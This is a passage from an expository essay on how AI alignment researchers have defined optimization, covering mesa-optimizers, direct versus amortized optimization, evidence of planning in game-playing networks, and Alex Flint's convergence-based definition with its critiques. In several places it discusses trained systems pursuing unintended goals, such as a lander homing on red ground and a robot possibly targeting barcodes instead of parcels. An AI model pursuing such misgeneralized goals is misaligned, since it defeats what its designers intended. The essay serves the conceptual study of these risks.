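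Demski also considered keeping half of the 2019 definition. A system would count as an inner optimizer if it represented its goal explicitly, separately from its knowledge of the world, whether or not it used search to combine the two. His reason was that when a system learns one bad habit by accident, there is no particular reason to expect it to learn a second that pushes in the same direction, unless both follow from a stored goal. The lander, for example, would set down in red craters but wouldn't paint more craters red.

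### Direct and amortized optimization

Barnett's network and a chess program both choose their moves well, but the chess program works out its move on the spot, while the network relies on work done in training. Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, named these two approaches in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A *direct* optimizer takes a new problem *x* and searches for the answer *y* that scores highest on it. An *amortized* optimizer does all its optimizing beforehand, by learning a function *f* from many examples of problems and their solutions, and then answers with *f*(*x*).

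The name comes from spreading the training time over many uses. Suppose a search takes 10 seconds per problem, while a network takes a million seconds to train and then a hundredth of a second per answer. The network takes less total time for more than about 100,000 problems.

Direct and amortized optimizers also respond differently to extra computing power. A direct chess program needs only the rules, and with enough computation it can search to any depth and find moves unlike any it has played before. An amortized player would have to learn from millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimizer finds the best answer, while the amortized one reaches only the best estimate that its examples support. Millidge concluded that amortized systems are probably safer, because their behaviour is likely to stay close to what they learned from, but recognized misgeneralization as the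 main remaining risk. Barnett's lander, an amortized system, misgeneralized in this way when a change of paint sent it to the wrong place.

AI systems often combine the two methods. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, searches for good moves using learned networks that suggest promising ones and judge positions. Millidge thinks people work in a similar way, acting on habit when a task is familiar or they are tired, and planning when the task is new and they have the energy. That would explain why Barnett and his critics could each find examples of human behaviour that supported their side.

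In these terms, the worry about mesa-optimizers is that training an amortized system might produce a direct optimizer inside it, because some problems are best solved from scratch each time. Millidge thought this would be difficult for the networks of the time, since they take a fixed number of steps to produce each output and search normally needs repetition and branching. He was unsure, and thought larger networks or different designs might change the answer.

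### Lookup tables, algebra and natural selection

Demski called search "an incredibly ambiguous concept", and in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* he described a continuum that starts with brute force, which tries every strategy. Searches that use rules of thumb to skip unpromising options come next, followed by methods such as binary search, which halves the remaining range at every step. Methods such as calculus are further along and find the answer without trying any others. Decision trees, which need only a few simple tests, are near the far end, and lookup tables, which need no computation beyond finding the right row, are at the end. Demski preferred to count all of these as search to avoid drawing a line. The 2019 definition does need a line, and three cases show how hard it is to place.

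A lookup table for noughts and crosses could list a best move for each of the 5,478 positions that can arise. It would play as well as a program that searches through all the remaining moves on every turn. Hubinger and colleagues write that a tabular model, which learns the correct output for each input separately, will never be a mesa-optimizer. This seems right, because the search happened when someone filled in the table, which, like the bottle cap, is a product of optimization but does not optimize anything itself.

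But suppose that the table lists the *value* of each position, as a win, a draw or a loss, and that a short program looks up the position each available move would lead to and plays the move with the best value. This program goes through possible outputs to find the one with the highest score, and it stores the scores explicitly. It seems to meet the definition of an optimizer, although it contains no information that the table of moves didn't already reflect. Barnett's key-collecting network has a similar last step, in which it scores each possible move and takes the highest. If that counts as search, so does an image classifier's choice of its highest-scoring label, yet Hubinger and colleagues say that classifiers in general are not optimizers. They must have meant more than one pass over a short list, but the definition doesn't specify how much more.

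A table is not a practical threat in a complicated world. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ possible positions, far too many to store, so any program that plays the whole game well has to compress what it knows. Demski similarly argues that trained networks' strategies will not literally be tables, and that compressed strategies can carry over to new situations, leading to wrong outcomes as well as right ones.

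The second hard case is a solver that uses algebra. Gradient ascent reaches the top of −(*x* − 3)² in many small steps, and satisfies the definition without difficulty. The same function can be written −*x*² + 6*x* − 9. For any function of the form −*ax*² + *bx* + *c* with *a* above zero, the highest point is at *x* = *b* ÷ 2*a*, so a solver that knows the formula divides 6 by 2 and returns 3. It contains an explicit objective, in the form of the numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and anyone who changes those numbers gets the top of a different curve. But it never considers any value of *x* other than the answer. Read literally, the definition excludes it for being too good at its job. (Such a one-shot solver also causes trouble for the definition that Alex Flint proposed in 2020.)

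To the engineer, a controller that calculates the best action for its objective by formula is at least as worrying as one that finds it by trial and error. Someone could keep the definition by broadening "search" to mean any procedure that takes in an objective and returns something that scores high on it. The formula would then qualify, but the table of moves still wouldn't, because nobody can give the table a new objective. This makes the definition depend almost entirely on the explicit objective rather than on searching, which brings it close to Demski's compromise.

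Natural selection is the reverse case, because it involves plenty of search but has no stored objective. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimizer whose objective is, to a first approximation, inclusive genetic fitness, which counts an organism's own reproductive success and its effect on that of its relatives. Every organism is a candidate in the search, but no part of nature contains a formula for fitness. The next generation descends from the organisms that reproduced. Taken literally, the definition therefore excludes natural selection, even though the paper's best-known comparison is to evolution. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny and offered it mainly as an illustration.

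Dropping the requirement that the objective be explicitly represented would let natural selection count as an optimizer. It would also let the marble in syrup count, since the marble passes through successively lower positions without representing its height. A defender of the looser definition would then have to explain why those positions don't count as a series of candidates, perhaps because the marble never has two of them to compare.

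### Finding search in trained networks

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They thought it would be hard to recognize, partly because researchers could see so little of what happens inside a network. By 2025, researchers had found something close to search in small game-playing networks. Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied a network with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get them stuck. They could read from the network's internal activity where it was going to push the boxes, and when they altered that activity, its moves changed accordingly. Its plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) partly reverse-engineered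 a network of the same type and found activity that worked like a score for competing paths and determined which ones survived. They also found that, unlike textbook search, the network handles each box separately and each layer has its own plans and scores. The evidence from chess is weaker. Jenner and colleagues (2024) showed that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents moves it expects later in the game, but a network can look ahead along one line without comparing many. The Sokoban network comes close to meeting the 2019 definition, although it has no single stored objective.

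People apply the term "optimizer" to language models much more loosely. Some say that every large model since GPT-3 has been a mesa-optimizer, because it gets better at a task as it reads examples in its prompt, while its weights stay the same. Others accept the label only in a weak sense, in which a model optimizes a little when it considers several ways to continue a sentence. Demski wrote that he had no idea whether GPT-3 searches internally. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* mentions that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems, perhaps with an internal procedure like gradient descent. It also treats step-by-step reasoning in text as a very basic form of direct optimization, because the model can use each output as input for the next, so the fixed amount of computation per output no longer limits the whole process. Developers have since trained models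 to reason at length before they answer. If such a model writes out four possible itineraries, compares their prices and books the cheapest, it has plainly searched for something that scores high on an explicit objective. But the user supplied the objective and the model wrote the candidates out as text, so whether the search was internal depends on whether that text counts as part of the system.

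## Optimizing systems defined by robust convergence, 2020

Whether a language model's written reasoning counts as internal search depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Alex Flint avoided that kind of question in *The ground of optimization*, posted in June 2020. He considers a whole physical system, including both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on, and asks where that system tends to end up, rather than looking inside it for the part that optimizes.

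Flint wanted one account of optimization that covered both a program finding the number that minimizes a formula and engineers getting more nails out of a factory for the same money. He thought both were cases of a physical system moving reliably towards a small set of end states.

In Flint's main wording, an *optimizing system* tends to evolve towards one of a set of configurations (the *target set*) from any starting point in a larger set (the *basin of attraction*). A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. The system must also keep tending towards the same target set when disturbed along the way. Flint's two other wordings require the target set to be small, while the main wording requires only that the basin be larger than the target set.

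Suppose someone seals a building crew inside a huge chamber with food, beds, power, materials and a blueprint. After some months the chamber contains a house. If an intruder takes down a wall one night, the crew puts it back up the next day. The basin includes every arrangement with living builders and usable materials, and the target set includes only those with a house that matches the blueprint. But if the intruder scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, nobody is left to build anything. Flint says that an optimizing system "dies" when a disturbance takes it outside its basin, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin.

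Flint took much of this from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time by a fixed rule. In that field, a basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to the same final state. *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (Santa Fe Institute, 2021) gives the example of a swinging pendulum, which ends up at its lowest point wherever it starts. Flint's target set corresponds to an *attractor*. He concluded that people discover optimizing systems more than they design them, because the world already has countless basins, and someone who wants a house can move the world into a suitable one and let it evolve from there.

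Flint's definition treats recovery from disturbance as the sign of optimization, while Yudkowsky's looks at how improbable a preferred outcome is. If someone fires a rifle at random and hits a coin a kilometre away, the result scores many bits on Yudkowsky's measure for anyone who wanted the coin hit. It doesn't meet Flint's definition, because a slight gust would have made the bullet miss and nothing would have brought it back. Flint's criterion is close to what Braithwaite meant by plasticity. It also makes Taylor's towed torpedo easier to deal with. The ship, cable, winch and torpedo together form an optimizing system because the torpedo reaches the ship despite being knocked off course, and nobody has to decide whether the torpedo has a purpose.

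### The square root of two

Flint's first worked example is a program that computes √2, which is about 1.41421. It does so by minimizing (*x*² − 2)², a formula that equals zero when *x* is √2. The program uses gradient descent, which moves the estimate downhill at each step by the slope times a step size. The slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), so with a step size of 0.1 the rule is

new *x* = *x* − 0.1 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

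At *x* = 1.0 the slope is −4, and the estimate rises to 1.4. At 1.4 the slope is −0.224, and the estimate rises to 1.4224, slightly too high. The next values are 1.4092, 1.4172 and 1.4124. Each is on the opposite side of √2 from the one before, and the error shrinks to roughly 60 per cent of its previous size at every step.

Flint considered what happens if someone opens a debugger and overwrites the estimate while the program is running. Most programs handle this badly. A web server, for example, will probably crash or send the wrong page if someone overwrites a variable it is using to answer a request. The square-root program carries on from the new number and, within limits, still arrives at √2. Here is what it does with several replacement values, again with a step size of 0.1.

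| Estimate overwritten with | Next three values | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.0948, 1.4458, 1.3936 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.4, −1.4224, −1.4092 | −√2 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2.2 | −0.2992, −0.5278, −0.8913 | −√2 |
| 2.6 | −2.3504, 0.9631, 1.3762 | √2 |
| 3 | −5.4, 53.3, −60,355 | It grows without limit |

Flint described the starting configurations as those in which the estimate is set to "each representable floating point number", meaning any number the computer can store. The table shows that the basin is much smaller. The formula is also zero at −√2, so a negative estimate usually ends up there. An estimate of exactly 0 is at the top of the hump between the two solutions, where the slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer. Above √7 (about 2.65) or below −√7, the slope is so steep that each correction overshoots by more than the last.

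A smaller step size widens the basin but doesn't remove the limit. The estimate diverges if it starts further from zero than √(2 + 1/(2*s*)), where *s* is the step size. Flint's code used a step size of 0.001, so the limit is about 22.4, and an estimate that starts at 25 would still diverge.

Between about 2.12 and 2.65, a starting point can lead to either solution, because the first correction moves the estimate across zero and the next may move it back. The ranges that lead to √2 and to −√2 alternate and get narrower as the starting point approaches √7. Some practical algorithms have this problem much more severely. *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization* (2007) reports that optimization algorithms tuned only for speed move in jumps, so they can reach different minima from starting points that are very close together. Their basins then have intricate, fractal-like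 edges.

None of this refutes the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge. He also allows a target set with several members, such as the low points of a bumpy valley. We can describe the program correctly by putting both √2 and −√2 in the target set and limiting the basin to estimates between −√7 and √7, apart from 0 and the few others that land exactly on 0. Strictly, the target set is two tiny intervals around these solutions, because Flint's code stops once the slope is below a hundred-millionth, which leaves the estimate within about 0.6 billionths of a solution. Two runs can therefore differ in their final digits, although Flint says that a disturbed run, given time to converge fully, gives the same answer to the last bit.

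### Robustness, duality and retargetability

The square-root program recovers from changes to only one variable. If someone overwrites the step size with 0.2, the estimate jumps around and never settles. Flint measures a system's *robustness* by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be.

Much of Flint's discussion of robustness concerns a ball in a valley. Nagel's independence condition excluded the ball, but Flint accepts it as a weak optimizing system. The ball won't reach the bottom if someone reshapes it into a cube or puts a fence across the slope. Adding a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom lets the system withstand many more disturbances, because the robot can, for example, lift the ball over the fence. Flint thinks that a series of intermediate systems connects the ball alone to the ball with a robot, and therefore that optimization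 is a matter of degree.

Calling the ball a weak case of optimization partly explains why it seems wrong to call it optimization at all. *Defining optimization* observes that most people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and a ball rolling downhill is none of these.

The robot also makes the system easier to break. Flipping a single bit in a critical part of its code could disable it, whereas hardly any microscopic change would keep the ball from rolling down by itself. Similarly, a self-driving car moved to another street finds a new route, but changing a few values in its computer's memory may disable it. Flint judges the ball with the robot to be more robust than the ball alone. This seems right, but the judgement depends on comparing disturbances as different as fences and flipped bits, and he gives no rule for doing so.

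The contrast between fences and flipped bits leads to his second measure, *duality*, which is the extent to which we can separate the part that does the optimizing (the engine) from the part it works on (the object). A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. The vase can start almost anywhere, but small changes to the robot can stop the process.

Flint's example of a system that isn't dualistic is a tree growing in a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil at the bottom and air above. Almost every arrangement of the atoms in the cube is a haze of gas, and only a tiny fraction contain a living tree. The basin consists of those arrangements, from a seed in the ground to a full-grown tree. In the target set, the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. This set is huge because the branches can divide in many ways. If someone cuts off a branch or moves some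 soil, the tree may end up a different shape but still reaches full size. Flint adds that a tree cut through at the base will sprout a new trunk. This is true of a hazel or a willow, but many conifers would die.

Flint then considers which part of the cube could be the engine. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't something inside the cube making this tree grow. The tree's DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and tiny changes to it can be disastrous. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell to read it and the rest of the tree to supply water and energy. Flint concludes that the tree doesn't divide into an engine and an object. He answers the objection that a tree has no intention to grow tall by saying that most optimizing systems have no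 central mind, and that human minds are less centralized than people think.

The third measure is *retargetability*, which is how easily a microscopic change can make the system converge just as reliably on a different target. Changing a few memory cells in the vase robot could give it another destination. Reversing a sign in the ball-carrying robot's code could make it take the ball to the highest point of the valley. No microscopic change can retarget a ball without a robot, because that would require reshaping the valley. The tree is in between, since making it grow leaves of a different shape would require editing the DNA in all of its cells at once. The square-root program is easy to retarget. With Flint's step size, replacing the 2 in the slope calculation with a 3 makes it converge on √3.

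Flint suggests that retargetability may point to something like the concept of an agent. If a small change to a system can make its target match our goals, we can make that change and leave the rest to the system. But retargetability is also a risk for engineers, because a tiny mistake in training can give the system the wrong target.

Barnett's lunar lander, which learned to follow the wrong colour, is a dangerous case that Flint's definition includes and a definition based on internal search misses. The lander and the moon together form an optimizing system because the lander comes down on red ground from many starting positions and corrects its course if something pushes it sideways. Someone could also retarget it by changing "red" to "blue" in its rules.

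### Systems that do not converge

Flint's main example of something that is not an optimizing system is a table of moving billiard balls. The balls always stop eventually, but if someone moves one a few inches while they are still rolling, they will probably come to rest in quite different places. He argues that the table has no small set of final arrangements that it returns to, and that there is no kind of disturbance it recovers from.

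Flint says that a satellite in orbit isn't an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its original orbit after a disturbance. If a collision pushes it into an orbit 10 kilometres higher, it stays there. Later in the essay, however, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop of states that a system settles into, and treats the loop as a target set. His first answer is better for a satellite without thrusters, because a limit cycle in the usual sense draws in nearby paths, and an orbit doesn't.

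Flint's example of an AI system that isn't an optimizing system is a neural network that identifies faces. Hubinger and colleagues had excluded such networks because they don't search. Flint's reason is presumably that the network passes an image through its layers once and produces a name, so if someone alters the numbers halfway through, the later layers have no target to return to. He uses the example to place his concept within a classification by Eric Drexler, a researcher who has argued that most useful AI systems are services rather than agents. Flint thinks optimizing systems are a narrower class than Drexler's AI services but a wider one than goal-directed agents, since trees are optimizing systems.

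Flint concludes that the universe as a whole isn't an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one. According to the second law of thermodynamics, it is moving towards maximum entropy, a state in which matter and energy are spread almost evenly. This looks like convergence on a target from any starting point, but nearly all possible configurations of the universe are already at or close to maximum entropy. The exceptions are the rare ones that contain things like stars and galaxies. The target set is therefore almost as large as the basin. If 999 of every 1,000 configurations had maximum entropy, ending up in one of them would count as about 0.0014 bits of optimization on Yudkowsky's measure, and the real proportion is far closer to one. Flint hedges because he words his definition in more than one way. The universe fails the version that requires a small target set but meets the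 version that requires the basin to be larger than the target set.

The second law also causes trouble for the examples that Flint accepts. If the building crew's chamber stays sealed for long enough, the power runs out, the house decays, and everything inside becomes a uniform gas. The same would happen to the tree, the robot and the computer, so strictly speaking nothing stays in its target set forever. Flint doesn't regard this as a serious problem, because scientists routinely study steady states that can't last. People likewise say that a thermostat keeps a house warm, even though it can't do so forever.

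He suggests two ways to make the definition more precise. One is to assume an outside source of power, such as sunlight for the tree, which means dropping the condition, in one of his wordings, that the system is physically closed. The other is to require convergence only up to some time *T*. For the building crew, *T* might be one year, long enough to finish the house and short enough for the food to last.

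### The bottle cap

In the bottle-cap example, Flint takes the system to be the bottle, the cap and the water. Its configurations are the possible positions of the water molecules inside or outside the bottle. The basin of attraction and the target set are both the set of configurations with all the water inside.

He gives two reasons why this isn't an optimizing system. First, the target set is no smaller than the basin. The water stays in place, as the molecules of a rock on a beach stay bound together, but it doesn't move from a wide range of arrangements into a narrower one. Second, the system doesn't recover from disturbances. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint points out that the second reason restates the first, because if stray molecules did return, the basin would include configurations with water outside and would be larger than the target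 set.

The test doesn't change the cap's ten bits but makes them irrelevant. Suppose the water is in ten equal portions, as before, and someone pours two of them onto the counter. The cap keeps the other eight in the bottle but doesn't replace the two that were lost, whereas a person whose job was to keep the bottle full would refill it from the tap.

Flint's condition comes from something that the crew, the tree and the square-root program all do and the cap doesn't. He would need it even without the bottle-cap example, so excluding the cap is more than monster-barring. The condition also fits the earlier example of the drilled bottle. Still, the verdict on the cap depends on what Flint counts as the basin, and critics soon questioned how he had chosen it.

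### Which part of the system is the optimizer

In Flint's analysis of the liver, the system is a person trying to make money, together with the whole economy. The basin includes the configurations in which the person is healthy, liver included, and has that goal. In the target configurations, the person's bank balance is high. Flint notes that a balance has no upper limit, so the system moves along a gradient and never reaches a fixed point. It qualifies as an optimizing system because it recovers from many setbacks. For example, a person who loses a job can look for another, and one who faces a large bill can work extra hours.

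Flint says that Filan's question of whether the liver is the optimizer has no answer. The liver is a complicated part that the system needs, but so are many others, and in general no single part does the optimizing. He compares the question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is the true source of a car's motion. He recommends giving up the concept of an optimizer in such cases and asking only whether the whole system is an optimizing system. Work by Scott Garrabrant and Demski inspired this view. It describes the problems theories of agency face when they separate an agent from the world, even though the agent is made of the same stuff and obeys the same laws.

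The comparison with orbiting is fair, because a planet and a star orbit each other, but the comparison with a car is weaker. A mechanic can say that the engine, not the fuel pump, drives the car, and that the pump supplies the engine. Some systems do have a part that does most of the optimizing, and Flint's own concept of duality can describe them.

Filan replied in the comments under the essay that he had never doubted that the liver is an optimizer of something. It performs various tasks fairly reliably and keeps conditions in the body stable. His rhetorical question had been whether the liver optimizes his income, and he thought it did not.

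Filan asked a yes-or-no question and considered the answer obvious, so telling him that it has no answer doesn't satisfy him. Yet Flint's definition can give that answer if we apply it to a smaller system made up of the liver, the blood, the pancreas and a supply of nutrients. When blood sugar rises or falls, the liver and pancreas bring it back to normal. This system converges on a narrow range of blood sugar from a wider one, so it is an optimizing system.

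If a thief takes a thousand dollars from the person's bank account, the person may work more to make up for it, but the liver and pancreas don't respond to the theft itself. The smaller system therefore has a target for blood sugar but not for money. Filan wanted this result, and it doesn't depend on who is describing the liver, as it would if complexity were measured relative to people's existing concepts. The result does require choosing a boundary for the smaller system that includes the pancreas, so strictly it applies to a group of organs and not to the liver alone.

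In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan also thought that the definition would give the right answer about his Go game. The system of both players, the board and Shin tends towards a win for Filan's side from many positions, and it recovers if he makes a few bad moves. His proviso about a weaker opponent makes sense because the two players pull the game towards different results, and the whole system converges on the result that the stronger one wants. But Filan's reading is generous, because the definition applies to the whole system, which would still converge on a win if he fell asleep and Shin took his place. On Flint's view, we can't say that Filan is the part doing the optimizing.

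The engineer needs to ask about a part because she is about to install one. Her controller will be in a highly dualistic system, much like the robot with the vase, so the arguments about trees and livers don't give her a reason to drop the question. Flint's definition does suggest a test. If she suspects that the delivery robot is converging on scanned barcodes instead of delivered parcels, she can move a barcode from its parcel to a lamp post and see which target the system recovers towards.

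She has to run the robot for that test, at least in simulation, whereas Filan had hoped for a definition that someone could check against the source code beforehand. Flint's definition allows this for simple enough programs. For example, anyone can work out from the update rule alone that the square-root program fails beyond √7. But nobody knows how to do the corresponding calculation for a neural network that steers a robot through a city, and it would have to cover the city as well as the network.

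## Objections to the convergence definition and attempts to repair it

Flint excluded the bottle cap by taking the arrangements with all the water inside the bottle as both the target set and the basin of attraction. A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory showed *The ground of optimization* to a colleague, who objected that the basin could just as well contain every arrangement of the water, inside the bottle or outside it. The target set would then be smaller than the basin, as the definition requires.

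She imagined a cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but never out. In a sealed room, molecules bounce around until each one hits the cap and gets trapped. The room is an optimizing system with the wider basin but not with Flint's, although the cap behaves the same way in both cases. A real cap would need a power supply to do this, because sorting molecules without one would break the second law of thermodynamics. An ordinary cap fails with either basin, since spilled water doesn't return to the bottle. Flint's conclusion about the ordinary cap therefore still holds, but she suggested always giving a system a basin larger than its target set, so that its behaviour determines whether it counts as an optimizing system.

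She found the same freedom in choosing what counts as a disturbance. Flint said that a billiard table has no target set because the balls can stop anywhere. But if no energy were lost to friction or collisions, each ball would eventually drop into a pocket and stay there. If we treat friction as an outside disturbance, the table tends towards having every ball in a pocket, even though friction stops it from getting there. The definition allows this because a system only has to tend towards its target set, not reach it. Similarly, a satellite without thrusters converges on crashing to the ground, because air resistance slowly drags it down. If the satellite has thrusters, it converges on its chosen orbit and air resistance counts as a disturbance.

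### Metal bars, decaying leaves and sealed boxes

If one half of an insulated metal bar is at 80 °C and the other at 20 °C, the whole bar ends up at about 50 °C. If someone holds a flame to it halfway through, it evens out again at a higher temperature. A commenter pointed out that this seems to meet Flint's definition, with the states of uniform temperature as the target set and almost every way of heating the bar, short of vaporizing it, in the basin. The bar even looks more robust than an AI system, because it still conducts heat after losing a small piece, whereas a similar loss to a computer may disable the AI running on it.

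The same commenter noticed that a bottle cap springs back after someone squeezes it. By Flint's definition, the cap optimizes for keeping its own shape, even if it doesn't optimize for keeping water in. The commenter liked the definition but worried about applying it to AI. A program might happen to keep the average size of its network weights within a narrow range, and an inspector would have to separate trivial regularities like this from ones that resemble dangerous subgoals. The commenter wanted the definition to include some measure of how interesting each case is.

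Another reader asked whether leaves optimize for becoming dirt, since nearly all of them decompose, and whether people optimize for getting wrinkled. Flint answered, as he had about the universe, that decay and ageing increase entropy, so the target set is almost as large as the whole space of configurations.

Whether this reply also excludes the metal bar depends on what we count. Suppose someone lays 1,000 coins heads up on a tray and shakes it for an hour. The number of heads will almost certainly end up between 450 and 550. That range covers 101 of the 1,001 possible numbers of heads, so by this count the tray converges on about a tenth of its possibilities. But if we count the arrangements of individual coins, about 99.9 per cent of them have between 450 and 550 heads, and the tray hardly converges at all. Similarly, the bar converges on a tiny set of temperature patterns, but that set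 contains nearly all the arrangements of its atoms.

The commenter who raised the metal bar made the same point about the universe and preferred to count overall descriptions, such as temperature and density, because people care about those. By that count, the universe is an extremely powerful but very slow optimizer. Flint's reply depends on counting exact arrangements instead.

Counting exact arrangements creates a worse problem. One reader argued that no closed physical system can meet the definition, because entropy never decreases and so the target set can never be smaller than the basin. The reader's example was a closed box of soil, air and fungal spores. If a growing tree is an optimizing system, a growing mushroom should be one too, but there are more ways to arrange the atoms in the box after the mushroom has grown than before. Flint's suggested time limit deals with eventual decay,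 but this objection applies while the mushroom is still growing.

*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) explains the difficulty more clearly by describing optimization as a reduction in entropy. A skilled chess player, for example, steers a game from many possible middle positions to the few in which the opponent's king is trapped. But entropy can't fall everywhere at once, because of the second law and the related fact that the laws of physics are reversible, meaning that the exact present state determines the exact past one. Two different starting arrangements can therefore never end up the same. If a closed box could start in any of a million exact arrangements, it can also finish in any of a million.

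Convergence is still possible for part of a system's state, such as the position of a ball rolling into a valley. Wherever the ball starts, it stops at the bottom, but it warms the grass and air in slightly different ways on the way down, so the complete arrangement of atoms does not converge. Flint gave this ball as an example of a system that moves towards a target along some dimensions and not others.

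Neither way of defining configurations clearly separates the metal bar from the building crew. If configurations are exact arrangements of everything in a closed system, the bar does not qualify, but neither do the crew, the tree or the mushroom. If they are only selected features, such as whether a house is standing, the crew qualifies and the bar may too. Armstrong's worry about which differences to ignore also applies here. One commenter thought that whether a system qualifies depends mostly on whether the target set feels like a natural class to the observer, which in turn depends on what the observer has seen before.

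### Black holes and programs that write zero

Richard Ngo passed on an example from the alignment researcher Ramana Kumar, in which someone puts a big black hole in the middle of a galaxy. By Flint's definition, the galaxy seems to become a system that optimizes for having a really big black hole there, at least for matter close enough to fall in, just as a ball in a valley optimizes for being at the bottom. Flint could call the ball a weak case, but not the black hole, since hardly any disturbance would stop it from absorbing nearby matter. By robustness alone, the black hole is a stronger optimizer than the robot that moves a vase. Only its lack of retargetability counts against it, because no microscopic change would make it gather matter somewhere else.

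Flint did accept one case that sounds equally odd. A commenter, Chantiel, imagined a little water in an upturned bottle cap. The water will evaporate from almost any starting arrangement, so the cap seems to optimize for being dry. If the cap is in a sealed container, the vapour may condense into a puddle elsewhere. Chantiel added that we can't exclude a system merely because it raises the entropy of its surroundings, since people and robots do this whenever they move. Flint pointed out that his own example was a cap on a bottle, but he agreed that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in one central place would be an optimizing system.

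Computer programs raise a similar problem without involving entropy. Suppose a program repeatedly sets a 64-bit variable to 0. The variable can start with any of 2⁶⁴ values, about 18 billion billion, and always ends with the same one. The program recovers from any change to the variable in one step, whereas the square-root program fails if its estimate starts too far from zero. If we judge optimization by the sizes of the basin and the target set, the program that writes zero is an excellent optimizer.

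The commenter who described this program also noticed that anyone can inflate a basin by changing the description of a system. For example, adding 100 imaginary switches that all return to "off" after each step makes the basin 2¹⁰⁰ times as large without changing the size of the target set. The commenter suggested using the simplest description of the system, though observers may disagree about what is simple. Ideally, two observers would agree to within a fixed amount, as they do with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Changing the programming language alters that length by at most a constant. The commenter suspected that no such guarantee was possible for optimizing systems.

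Flint requires the system to be physical, which rules out the imaginary switches. But a program that keeps wiping 100 real memory cells has the same effect on the numbers.

### A solver that finishes in one pass

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the opposite objection, that the definition leaves out clear cases of optimization. He described a program that finds the best point on a curve by working out a formula for the slope and solving for where it is zero. The algebraic solver that divided 6 by 2 and returned 3 is one such program. It has no series of improving estimates that someone could disturb. More broadly, he objected that the definition requires time, because a system needs a starting state and a final state in the same space to move from outside the target set to inside it.

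Flint found the example fascinating and asked why that was a problem. He argued that one-pass methods are rare in practice. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve several linear equations, subtracts multiples of one equation from another until each unknown can be read off. Flint said that it is so unstable that people usually use the singular value decomposition (SVD) instead, which breaks a table of numbers into simpler factors by repeated approximation. For polynomial equations, they turn the problem into one that an iterative method can solve. Even the quadratic formula contains a square root, which computers usually find iteratively. But Flint overstated the case against elimination. Standard software uses it to solve most ordinary sets of linear equations, reordering the rows to limit rounding errors.

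His main reply was about what happens when someone flips a bit in the computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. For example, the equations 2*x* + *y* = 5 and *x* + 3*y* = 10 have the solution *x* = 1 and *y* = 3. Elimination subtracts half of the first equation from the second, which leaves 2.5*y* = 7.5. If a flipped bit turns 7.5 into 5.5, the program calculates *y* = 2.2 and then *x* = 1.4, and no later step corrects the error.

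An iterative program could instead guess *y*, use the first equation to find *x*, use the second to find a better *y*, and repeat. If someone overwrites *y* with 2.2, its next values are about 2.87, 2.98 and 2.996. Each round reduces the error to a sixth.

Flint said that the SVD also drives such errors back to zero. This is true of iterative methods that keep the original problem in memory and refine an estimate, but many SVD routines overwrite the original numbers as they go. A flipped bit then changes the problem, and the routine accurately solves the changed version. So a program, even an iterative one, has the property Flint cares about only if it keeps checking its answer against a stored copy of the problem.

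Flint admitted that people would normally call one-pass methods optimization, so his definition doesn't match ordinary usage. He was more interested in processes that keep pushing the world towards a target despite disturbances, which he considered central to AI and agency. In effect, he kept the definition for those processes, though he allowed that "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them.

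Wentworth objected that the iterative steps inside these solvers work on subproblems. The square-root routine inside the quadratic formula, for example, reduces the error in a square root, not the quantity that the user wants to optimize. An AI system might likewise use iterative search on small pieces of a problem and then combine the results in one pass. Even if each piece pursued the right objective, the whole system might not. Wentworth thought a lot of reasoning works this way.

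He also saw no reason for time to be part of the concept, since the usual optimization problem, "find the *x* that makes *f*(*x*) largest", doesn't involve it. A distributed system can test many options at once and then pick the best. In a *heap*, which stores numbers in a tree, the values improve along every path from the leaves to the root, but the steps along a path are not moments in time.

One reader proposed using "maximizer" for something that finds the highest value and "optimizer" for something that improves its state step by step. Some optimizers in this sense get stuck before reaching the maximum. The proposal would end the verbal dispute, but the engineer has as much reason to worry about a controller that finds the best plan in one pass as about one that improves its plan step by step.

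Another commenter argued that the solver meets Flint's definition after all. The program writes its answer to a register, a small storage location in the computer. The register can contain anything beforehand and contains the solution afterwards, so the basin includes every possible content and the target set has one member. Wentworth objected that the same argument would make any deterministic program with an output an optimizer. The commenter more or less agreed, adding that a program with a fixed output would, if anything, be a better optimizer than an iterative one, because it reaches the target sooner. Wentworth still thought that the solver was an optimizer in a much stronger sense than a random program, and that a definition should explain that sense.

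Retargetability seems to separate the solver from the program that writes zero, but not from an adding machine. The solver finds the new highest point when someone changes the numbers that describe the curve, but an adding machine also gives a different output when someone changes its input. The solver differs because its output is the best one by some standard, and a basin and a target set don't contain a standard.

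### Guarding a chess set and going ever faster

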